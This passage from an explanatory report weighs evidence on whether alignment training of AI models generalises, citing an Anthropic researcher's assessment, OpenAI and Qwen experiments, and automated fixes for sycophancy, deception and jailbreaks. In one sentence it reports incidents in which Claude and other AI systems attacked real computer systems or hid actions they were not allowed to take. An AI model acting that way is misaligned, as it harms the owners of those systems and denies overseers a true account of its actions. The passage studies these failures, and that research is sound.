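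Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's judgement, not an experimental result. But Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so the assessment presumably covers models trained this way. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

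### Why some training carried over

The Qwen experiment changed one behaviour by weakening what the models learned from bad examples, and its training data had no dedicated examples of refusing harmful requests. OpenAI, by contrast, rewarded 15 kinds of good behaviour, and Anthropic's most successful data gave reasons that could apply to many situations. A model that learns why it should not deceive people can apply that reasoning to new cases. If it has only learned to flatter less, it may still have no reason to refuse a harmful request.

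OpenAI's improvements on 44 of 53 benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence of a single habit of pleasing than they might seem. The training covered so many traits that most of the benchmarks probably tested something close to one of them. Even the health-only model was trained on its traits across many kinds of problem, so its results show that good behaviour can spread from one subject to another, but not that correcting one fault also corrects the rest.

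Targeted training can still work well for the fault it targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, one at a time. The problems included sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If developers can produce such fixes cheaply, they may not need a single fix for every problem, though they would have to check that the fixes do not undo one another.

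A more direct test of the original idea would repeat OpenAI's experiment with a reward for only one trait, such as correcting users who are wrong, and then measure refusals, over-refusal and calibration. A second run could reward only appropriate refusals and measure sycophancy.
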